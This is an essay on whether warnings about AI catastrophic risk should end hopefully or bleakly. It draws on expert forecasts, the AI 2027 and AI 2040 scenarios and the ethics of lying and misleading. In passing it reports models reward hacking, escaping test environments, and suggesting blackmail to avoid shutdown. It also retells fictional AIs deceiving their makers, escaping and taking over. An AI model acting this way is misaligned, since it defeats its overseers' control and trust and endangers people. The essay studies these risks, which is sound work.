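# Hopeful Endings or Honest Pessimism in Communicating AI Catastrophic Risk

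## What a communicator chooses when ending a warning about AI

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. A growing number of films, books, YouTube videos and forecasts warn the public about it. Many of their creators think a catastrophe is likely, and all of them have to decide how to end the warning.

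A documentary director who believes that disaster is more likely than not has finished her interviews and has five minutes of film left to fill. Without changing the first eighty-five minutes, she could close on engineers at work, with a narrator who trusts them to manage. She could also close on the laws that would make the technology safe, or on her own view that the odds are bad.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

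The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Some researchers think they could succeed within a few years. One is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that if the pace since 2018 holds, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster.

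Such systems would be less alarming if developers could reliably make them pursue what people intend, a problem researchers call alignment. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the interviewer Mounk that developers grow modern AI rather than build it. An automatic process repeatedly adjusts trillions of numbers inside the model until the model performs well. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but there was no such line to find when a chatbot threatened a reporter a few years ago.

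In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano and Wiblin trace the danger to what training rewards. Developers reward models for high scores, which a model can earn by doing the task or by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). The damage was small, but Christiano fears that the same behaviour in far more powerful systems would do irreversible harm.

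Competition makes it hard to stop and fix this. A rival may overtake a company that pauses, and governments have the same worry about each other. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes the United States and China, and their AI companies, as caught in a race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Soares concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence, everybody on the planet will most likely die.

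### How far the experts disagree

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as anyone else. He said he had no model that could produce a number, but he would put the chance at about even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower.

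His earlier estimates make it clearer what he meant by "high". In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He may have raised those figures since, because over roughly the same two months his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating rose from one half to about two thirds. Still, many people who hear "high risk" will imagine something well above 15%.

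The broadest evidence on what researchers think comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Just over half said at least 10%, and about a quarter said at least 25%. Another quarter said 1% or less, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

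The survey has weaknesses that Portfolio also describes. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. They analysed 1,580 of the answers after removing those from people invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew names from. The answers also predate the incidents of summer 2026.

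Professional forecasters have tended to give much lower numbers. In an earlier study, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction caused by AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote the takeover scenario AI 2027, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

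Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. A takeover within three years, extinction by 2100 and a billion deaths by 2050 are different events, so their probabilities shouldn't be averaged. But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and another group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

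The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share that last group's doubt and take it further. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people trust percentages because they usually come from a tested method, and that forecasts of extinction have no such method. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they wrote that AI may change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, also thinks that people overstate the takeover risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he said the greater danger is that a few actors gain control of AI and, through it, of what everyone reads and hears.

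The director can find a qualified expert to support almost any last line she writes, so she cannot decide how to end by deferring to experts.

### Four kinds of ending

Endings differ in what they lead the audience to believe about the outcome and about the use of acting.

| Kind of ending | What the audience takes away | An invented closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Things will probably be fine. | "People have tamed every dangerous machine they ever built, and they will tame this one." |
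| Conditional | A good outcome is possible, and it depends on particular actions. | "The inspectors got into the data centres and the treaty held. It starts with a vote this spring." |
| Pessimistic | Disaster is likely, but people can still avoid it. | "We will probably lose control of these machines. We could still decide not to build them." |
| Fatalistic | It is too late to change the outcome. | "The time to stop was two years ago, and nobody stopped." |

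Critics of gloomy films often confuse the last two endings. The closing lines may sound similar, but only the pessimistic ending leaves the viewer with something to do. The conditional and pessimistic endings are also more alike than they seem, since a director who thinks disaster is 70% likely could sincerely choose either.

A maker who does not want to end on the bleak conclusion can omit it or soften it by stating it more weakly than they believe it. The director softens it if she thinks disaster is more likely than not but has her narrator say that "some experts see cause for concern". She omits it if the film explains how companies train AI, shows what went wrong in July 2026, and stops before anybody gives odds.

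Some communicators soften their warnings, and others leave out the worst forecasts. Coxon accused AI executives of choosing sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that videos backed by AI safety groups do not always mention the direst forecasts. Some cover only how fast AI is improving, or odd things that existing systems have done.

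A warning is harder to classify when it states everything but still barely registers with readers. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that paragraphs of dry qualifiers bury the threat. Shlegeris stated the number plainly and may have meant every qualifier, but a hurried reader could still come away less worried than he is.

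### What "pessimism" can mean

People who argue about endings use "pessimism" to mean a high probability of disaster, a bleak tone, or the belief that action is useless. Any of these can occur without the others.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His tone was light despite the grim estimate. Harford remarked on the message's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark", and Wennerberg compared it to a fun fact about the hobbies of Anthropic's staff. Christiano's lectures were grim in both estimate and tone, but he devoted all of the third to what people should do, including shared safety standards, international coordination and slower development.

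Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate for whom the lectures are named, said in November 2026 that he was not pessimistic and that AI could bring a wonderful future, according to HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告：奧特曼與馬斯克等人只顧賺錢 罔顧AI風險*. In the same interview he predicted a large AI accident that year or the next, such as a mass blackout. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, so he thinks survival is much more likely, but he does not see this as a reason to relax. In an interview that the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026) reported, he compares the situation to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

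In these terms, a pessimistic ending gives disaster a high probability, and a fatalistic ending adds the belief that action is useless. Either can be solemn, flat or funny. Someone who expects disaster can still hope, because hope means wishing for an outcome one thinks possible, while optimism means thinking it likely.

### Who makes the warnings and who watches them

For about a decade, wealthy donors who worried about AI paid mostly for research and for persuading elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a recent shift towards the general public, largely through paid work with established video creators. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.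 The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts in that time are about AI's effects on society.

Others make the videos themselves. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, employs a writer to make videos; in *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse invites questions about AI risk and warns that his answers "may be bleak". The trailer for The AI Doc, a documentary shown in cinemas, had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

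Books reach fewer people but sometimes powerful ones. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger TheZvi credits the book with persuading US Congressman Greg Casar that the risk of extinction is real.

A video's presenter does not always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, the face of SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly, and that he is a very optimistic person. An upbeat ending from him would express his own view rather than soften it, whatever ControlAI, the sponsor, believes.

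View counts are a poor guide to which ending works, because YouTube counts a view before the last minute plays, and many viewers have left by then. Views also depend on the title. Spartz's video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the darker title brought the video to 10 million views.

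### The case for each side

Those who favour a hopeful ending argue that people who expect doom look away or give up, and that seeing a good outcome within reach gives people something to work for. Some also think the frightening forecasts are too weak to end on. Ajker Patrika reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, calls such predictions harmful and says that scaring people does society no good.

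Those who favour ending on the bleak conclusion argue that communicators who believe it owe it to their audience to say so, because nobody can judge from a softened version how urgently to act. They add that people who learn the bleak view late have less time to act and may stop trusting whoever reassured them.

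## What an ending tells the audience about the odds

Viewers will leave the director's film with some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, even if nobody on screen gives a number. A film has time to show only one or two possible futures, and people tend to think an outcome is more likely once they have pictured it.

### How picturing an event makes it seem likelier

Psychologists found this effect in experiments in the 1970s. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the US presidential election shortly before the 1976 vote, and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The people who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the other group did. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

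The effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vague or hidden ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined catching the easy version thought they were more likely to get it than students who had only read the description, but those who tried to imagine the hard version thought they were less likely to get it.

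For most people, an AI takeover is hard to picture, more like the inflamed liver than the headache. If films have the same effect, a narrator who asks viewers to imagine "loss of control" without showing it could leave them less worried than before, while a detailed scene could leave them more worried.

Detail can even make people break the rules of probability. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the detailed version and 0.14% for the plain one, according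 to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the story feel more believable.

A second story can weaken the first one's influence on people's estimates. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman found that people who explained how two different outcomes might happen gave less biased estimates than people who explained only one. But this worked only when people found the alternative plausible.

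These exercises were short, and the researchers asked for estimates soon afterwards. A feature film could have a larger effect because it is longer and more vivid, or a smaller one because viewers know somebody is trying to persuade them.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, has two endings. In it, AI systems take over more and more of the research at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, one of them, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 does not share its makers' goals, and it lies to them. After a newspaper publishes the researchers' concerns, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese project is only two months behind.

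In the Race ending, the committee lets Agent-4 carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to humans. The successor wins people's trust through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and officials soon rely on it for nearly everything. American and Chinese AI systems then arrange a peace treaty that really serves the AIs. Diseases and poverty largely disappear, and most people conclude that the worriers were wrong. In mid-2030 the AI needs the land that humans occupy, so it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

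In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozent outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research. Because the copies cannot coordinate their answers, they contradict one another and reveal the deception. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system that reasons in English, so researchers can read its thoughts. With its help they find a training method that works, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligence that appears to do what its makers want. The United States makes a deal with China's AI, which is still misaligned, and humans go on to settle the solar system.

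Even in this ending, a small, mostly unelected committee controls the superintelligence, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up that power. *AI 2027* states in one notice that the Slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that its authors do not endorse many of the actions in either branch. In a second notice, at the end, it states that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The authors describe the ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck and a great deal of effort.

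The Race ending of AI 2027 came first. Its authors repeatedly asked themselves what would happen next, without aiming for any particular conclusion, and arrived at extinction. They then wrote the Slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. For that ending, they chose the outcome in advance, with humans staying in control, and looked for the most likely way to reach it, so only the Race ending is a forecast.

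A casual reader could easily miss this difference. The website invites readers to choose an ending, which might suggest that the two are about equally likely, and the story itself doesn't give a probability for either. The notices help people who read the whole thing, but someone retelling the story in a video or newspaper column can leave them out.

### The objection to the hopeful ending

Six days after *AI 2027* was published, Max Harms objected that the Race ending was its only realistic path and that the Slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He admired the scenario and had been telling lots of people to read it. His essay, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, appeared in a series in which people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute speak for themselves.

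For example, Harms argued that Agent-4 would probably have read AI 2027 and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would escape from its data centres beforehand. He expected political leaders to treat misalignment as a management problem and ask for better oversight, when they needed a different kind of mind. He also thought that if one country paused, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, some developers would move their models elsewhere. Finally, he doubted that American politics would stay calm enough for the story to happen.

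Harms did not want the authors to remove the ending. He wrote that exercises in hope are good but need to be "flagged as such", and he had written one himself the year before. The authors did fairly well by that standard, because they flagged their ending twice. His complaint applies more strongly to a film, which may show a notice for three seconds after ten minutes of rockets and cured diseases.

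Hirt and Markman's finding gives the authors another reason to care about miracles in the hopeful ending. A hopeful second ending should make readers less certain of the first, but only if they find the hopeful one believable. Readers who spot the miracles may conclude that nobody could think of a realistic way out, and become more pessimistic than if the authors had written only the Race. One author said the team had also tried to write a good ending closer to what they would endorse, in which both countries stop and sign a treaty, but had struggled to make it feel realistic.

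Harms also pointed out a problem with both endings. The authors chose the most plausible next step each time, which makes the story run more smoothly than real life. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. Every step is likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Real projects run late for similar reasons, because each stage has a sensible estimate but the plan leaves no room for a strike or a lawsuit. Harms therefore expected events to take longer than the scenario shows, and predicted that people would later mock it for being too fast.

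Many other sequences of events could also end with humans losing or keeping control, so an 11% chance for one story does not mean an 11% chance for its ending. Harms doubts that a superintelligence would need a bioweapon, but he still expects a catastrophe. A viewer who finds the bioweapon scene far-fetched has good reason to doubt it, but only a weak reason to doubt the overall risk.

### A hopeful story with stated odds

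In July 2026 most of the same team published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which things go much better. They introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it is plausible enough to aim for. Its subtitle calls it the least bad plan they know of.

The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes in detail. In 2029 the American president proposes that the two countries slow down together, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and both stop training new models for a while. Research restarts in 2030 under rules that make almost all of it public. Developers bring AI up to the level of top human experts by 2035 and then pause. Over the next five years, those systems help researchers solve alignment.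 A careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

The authors made this ending possible by having America make only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, says this openly in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he calls Plan A a wish list and a positive vision. The authors also state on the scenario's front page that it is not their best guess about the future. The tone may still affect what people expect. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, observes that the story's "vibes" suggest that handing control to AI will go well, although the authors seem careful not to call it wise.

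The amount of detail could mislead too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sketches four other plans, including a race at nearly full speed, which its authors consider the most likely. These plans get much shorter treatment, and one author said in a discussion of *AI 2040* that the sketches trail off and end ambiguously. A reader who knows only this scenario therefore gets a full picture of an unlikely future and an unfinished one of the future the authors expect.

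Unlike most storytellers, the team has published odds. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), it gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Working out the risk with and without a deal

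Two of those figures imply that this route to safety is unlikely. If the deal has a 5% chance of happening and avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe this way is about 4%. If the deal has a 20% chance of happening, that rises to 17%.

The total risk also depends on what happens without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions, so 60% is a reasonable illustrative figure. If *p* is the chance of a deal, the total chance of catastrophe is 15% × *p* + 60% × (1 − *p*). The table splits the possible futures into four groups.

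| Outcome | If a deal has a 5% chance | If a deal has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deal, no catastrophe | 4.25% | 17% |
| Deal, catastrophe | 0.75% | 3% |
| No deal, no catastrophe | 38% | 32% |
| No deal, catastrophe | 57% | 48% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 57.75% | 51% |

The total risk is about 51–58%, so an accurate forecaster would say that disaster is more likely than not. But the deal cuts the risk from 60% to 15%, so every extra 10 percentage points on the chance of a deal takes 4.5 points off the total. Someone who believes these numbers can give a bleak forecast and still have a strong reason to work for the deal.

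The 45 points give a viewer a reason to act only if the deal itself lowers the risk and the viewer can help make a deal more likely, raising *p*. Two countries that could agree to inspect each other's data centres might also be more careful in other ways, and some of the difference would then exist even without a treaty.

The table also shows that most of the futures without a catastrophe include no deal. In those futures people avoid disaster some other way, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easier than Kokotajlo fears. A film that ends with a signed treaty and a safe world shows the result of a good decision, but on these numbers a treaty is not the most likely way to survive.

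The 60% is an assumption, but the team's own estimates imply a similar figure. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 40% if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and 25% in a near-full-speed race. By these estimates, the risk is 28% with the deal and 75% in the race, a difference of 47 points. Hamamoto also gives the team's odds that each plan happens. Weighting Lifland's estimates for the plans other than Plan A by the midpoints of those odds gives a risk of about 65%. This figure is rough because it leaves out an indefinite halt, for which Lifland gave no estimate, and because he is not confident in his exact numbers. The odds of Plan A itself are slightly lower in this source, at 3–15%.

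Lifland's figures also help in judging how likely each ending of AI 2027 is. AI 2040 points readers to the Slowdown ending as a continuation of the plan in which the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety. If that plan avoids a takeover only 40% of the time, the Slowdown ending shows the less likely result of choosing it. The Race ending shows the more likely result of racing. The comparison is rough because the scenarios start in different years, but it supports Harms's view that the two endings are not equally realistic.

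Humanity could avoid a takeover and still not get a good future. Lifland gives only a 42% chance of a great future under Plan A, against 10% in the race. A narrator who says that the treaty "saves the world" would be confusing an averted takeover with a good future.

### Which endings report both numbers

Suppose the director accepts the illustrative figures. A reassuring ending would be wrong, because she thinks disaster is more likely than not. A fatalistic ending would also be wrong. It might leave viewers with roughly the right idea of the total risk, but it would imply that nothing can change that risk, when she believes a deal would remove three quarters of it.

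A conditional ending about inspectors and a treaty shows viewers what would help and lets them see it working, which is the more useful half of her view. They don't learn that she gives the treaty at most a one-in-five chance, and after watching it succeed they may think it much likelier. If the film's treaty also removes every danger, they don't learn about the remaining 15% risk either.

A pessimistic ending comes closer, but it can still leave out how much difference a deal would make and how likely the director thinks a deal is.

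She could report everything in a pessimistic but conditional ending of a few sentences: "I think we will probably lose control of AI. An agreement to slow down, with inspections, could cut the risk from about 60% to about 15%. I don't expect governments to sign one unless a lot more people demand it."

A film's images need to convey the same odds as its text. If the experiments on imagining apply to films, a line of text about a 5–20% chance will probably not offset ten minutes of scenes in which a treaty goes well. The director could also show the negotiations failing, or return to the present, where nobody has signed a treaty. AI 2040 has the same problem in print, because the story is easy to find but Lifland's comparison of the plans is in a supplement.

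### When a bleak ending overstates the danger

So far we have assumed that the director is right about the odds. But many experts would reject her 60% estimate. If they are right, a bleak ending would mislead her audience as badly as a hopeful one would if she is right.

Changing the assumption changes both conclusions. Suppose the risk without a deal is 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and a deal again removes three quarters of it. The risk with a deal is then 2.5%, and the total risk is about 9.6% if a deal has a 5% chance and 8.5% if it has a 20% chance. Catastrophe is now unlikely, though a fall of 7.5 points would still be worth a lot of effort. If the risk without a deal is 1%, and about a quarter of the respondents put the risk no higher than that, a deal lowers it by less than one point and the deal's drawbacks matter far more. An audience that hears only "we will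 probably lose control" cannot tell that qualified people start from such different numbers.

A vivid scene can also hide a disputed step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned the bioweapon in the Race ending. He argued that defenders could also use the extremely advanced technology that the scenario has by 2030. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He also wanted individuals to have AI systems loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the Race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

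That reply is a fair reading of the story, because filters don't help much if the AI installing them is working against people. But the argument then depends on whether everyone would fail at alignment for so long, and experts disagree about that. A viewer watching people die in the streets has no reason to notice that the scene assumes this failure.

People also repeat vivid endings without their context. In February 2026, Cityview (2026), a magazine in Des Moines, Iowa, presented AI 2027 as a forecast of "total extinction" and quoted the passage about the bioweapons, though it did call this the grimmest scenario. People misread probabilities in a similar way. A July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo ran under a headline giving AI a 70% chance of going horribly wrong. Hamamoto explains that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, but many people took the figure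 as the chance of human extinction.

A maker can reduce this problem by saying whose estimate the ending reflects and what event that estimate covers. Saying "I think" and adding one sentence about experts who disagree takes about five seconds. Viewers would then know that the 60% was the director's own estimate, though this would not make it correct.

Another option is to show more futures. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, written for policymakers, has five scenarios with two endings each. In one of the five, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also uses several scenarios instead of one forecast. This suits officials, who have to prepare for more than one future. It is less helpful to viewers who want to know how worried to be, because they might think that each of ten endings shown without probabilities has a one-in-ten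 chance.

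## When softening a bleak conclusion is dishonest

A director who thinks disaster is more likely than not could still keep that view out of the film's last five minutes. She could lie by having the narrator say something she believes is false, mislead by choosing true material that points the other way, or withhold her view by ending the film early. Philosophers disagree about how much the differences between lying, misleading and withholding matter.

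### Lying, misleading and withholding

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, defines lying and misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Roughly, people lie when they say something they believe is false in a setting where they are vouching for its truth. An actor who shouts on stage that the castle is burning isn't lying, because nobody thinks the actor is vouching for it. People mislead when they say something they believe is true and expect the listener to draw a false conclusion from it.

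Saul concludes that misleading someone is usually no more acceptable than lying to them, although many people feel it is less wrong. In her counterexample, George wants to kill Frieda and knows that she has a deadly peanut allergy. He cooks her dinner in peanut oil, and when she asks about it, he truthfully says that he didn't put any peanuts in. George seems no better than a poisoner who lies. Saul makes an exception for settings such as a courtroom, where an opposing lawyer has the job of asking the next question, but nobody has that job in a cinema.

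Withholding is harder to condemn, because people leave out most of what they know whenever they speak. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson argues that leaving something out can still deceive if the other person has good reason to expect to be told. For example, a tax adviser who doesn't mention a deduction deceives the client, who will assume there wasn't one, while a stranger at a bus stop who keeps quiet about the same deduction doesn't deceive anyone.

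### Three ways to soften the film

Suppose a documentary about AI risk ends with its narrator, who speaks for the director, saying "We will be fine." The director thinks this is probably false, and a documentary's narrator vouches for what he says, so the line is a lie. If she instead gives the line to an engineer who believes it, nobody lies. But viewers tend to treat the last speaker's view as the film's conclusion, and if she put the engineer last for that reason, she has misled them.

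A researcher with a lower estimate of the risk, such as 10%, could honestly say nearly the same thing, that we will probably be fine. But if the researcher thinks nobody should accept a 10% risk, as Hinton does in his bus example, this would still mislead viewers who took it to mean they could relax.

The director could instead end on true good news, with an accurate scene of engineers catching a deceptive model before its release. To check whether this misleads, she can imagine adding the sentence she left out: "They caught this one, and I think they will probably miss a later one." If that would change what most viewers take away, the scene on its own gives them a false idea of her view. The line "some experts see cause for concern" is also true but misleading, because viewers will assume that the person who chose it is only mildly concerned.

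If she ends the film before the conclusion, whether that is dishonest depends on what she has led viewers to expect. A ten-minute explainer on how companies train chatbots can stop once it has explained that. But if the film is called "Will AI Kill Us?", viewers who hear no frightening answer in ninety minutes may assume she doesn't have one, and her silence then works like the tax adviser's.

### How much the audience is owed

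Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, write in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever your intentions. They want people to state their true beliefs about grave matters in public, a much stricter standard than avoiding false statements.

A reader replied that people don't use the word "lie" this way, and that the essay would have been better if it had accused people of misleading. Alfour answered such complaints in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, by defining a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. His definition includes omissions, misdirection and even accidents.

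The part of this definition about the world is too broad. If the experts who put the risk at 1% are right, a director who sincerely tells viewers 60% makes them more wrong, and a sceptic could have predicted it. The definition would then make her a liar for saying what she thinks. Alfour accepts a similar result when he says that honest people can lie consistently by repeating their group's bad arguments. But a definition that covers sincere people who are mistaken is not much use for identifying dishonest ones.

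The part about the speaker's beliefs is more useful, and the director could test her film against it. She could show a rough cut to twenty people and ask what odds of catastrophe they think she gives. If most of them guess 5% and she believes 60%, the film misrepresents her view. If most say they have no idea, she has withheld her view without misleading them.

Nobody can state everything they believe, so a filmmaker could not meet a duty of full disclosure. It is more reasonable to require that she not mislead viewers about her own answer to the question her film raises, and that she answer sincerely if an interviewer asks. If she has presented the film as her guide to how worried viewers should be, she also owes them that answer.

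### The case for bluntness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees candour partly as something people deserve. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), he described people outside the industry who hear about the risk of extinction and say that perhaps nobody should build such a system. He wrote that people this sane should hear "how bad the situation actually is" and should not be told that a six-month pause would fix it.

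Leahy and Alfour worry more about how silence affects a group. They had met many people who thought AI development should stop but considered a stop infeasible, and so publicly backed something milder, such as responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Suppose ten researchers all privately want a stop, but each endorses the milder policy to seem reasonable. Each sees nine moderates and concludes that no one else supports a stop. Leahy and Alfour report that, for this reason, people often told them they were in the minority.

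The public can end up wrong about what experts think even if every public statement is true. Preventing this harm gives each expert a reason to speak, whether or not that expert is right about AI. The argument is weaker for a single documentary, because viewers learn little from it about the balance of expert opinion unless its makers present it as representative.

Soares makes a more practical argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so people who seem ashamed of their fears teach others to find those fears shameful, while people who treat the danger as obvious and serious are taken more seriously. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material.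 The official replied that his own worries were much bigger and included a superintelligence wiping everyone out, starting in perhaps three years.

Soares also thinks mild proposals look suspicious. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought the veto supported his advice, because politicians were talking about red tape and competition with China. He asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would respond by demanding annual reports.

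Soares admits that the veto fits both stories. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage*, a critic asked whose mind a tougher bill would have changed, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would have opposed a tougher one even more. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he added that this might be hindsight.

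Soares's newer evidence came from advance readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He recalls that they approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. That is a good result for such a blunt book, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the famous people they cold-emailed replied. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, which many of Soares's colleagues had doubted. They can't show that a blunt warning works better than a mild one, because nobody sent a gentler manuscript to a comparable group.

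Soares uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out what you think, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. The director could follow his advice and still keep a quiet tone.

### "Death with Dignity" and its readers

The bleakest of these texts is Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity's prospects were so poor that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". People who aim only at success find it hard to keep working at such odds, so he proposed that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity.

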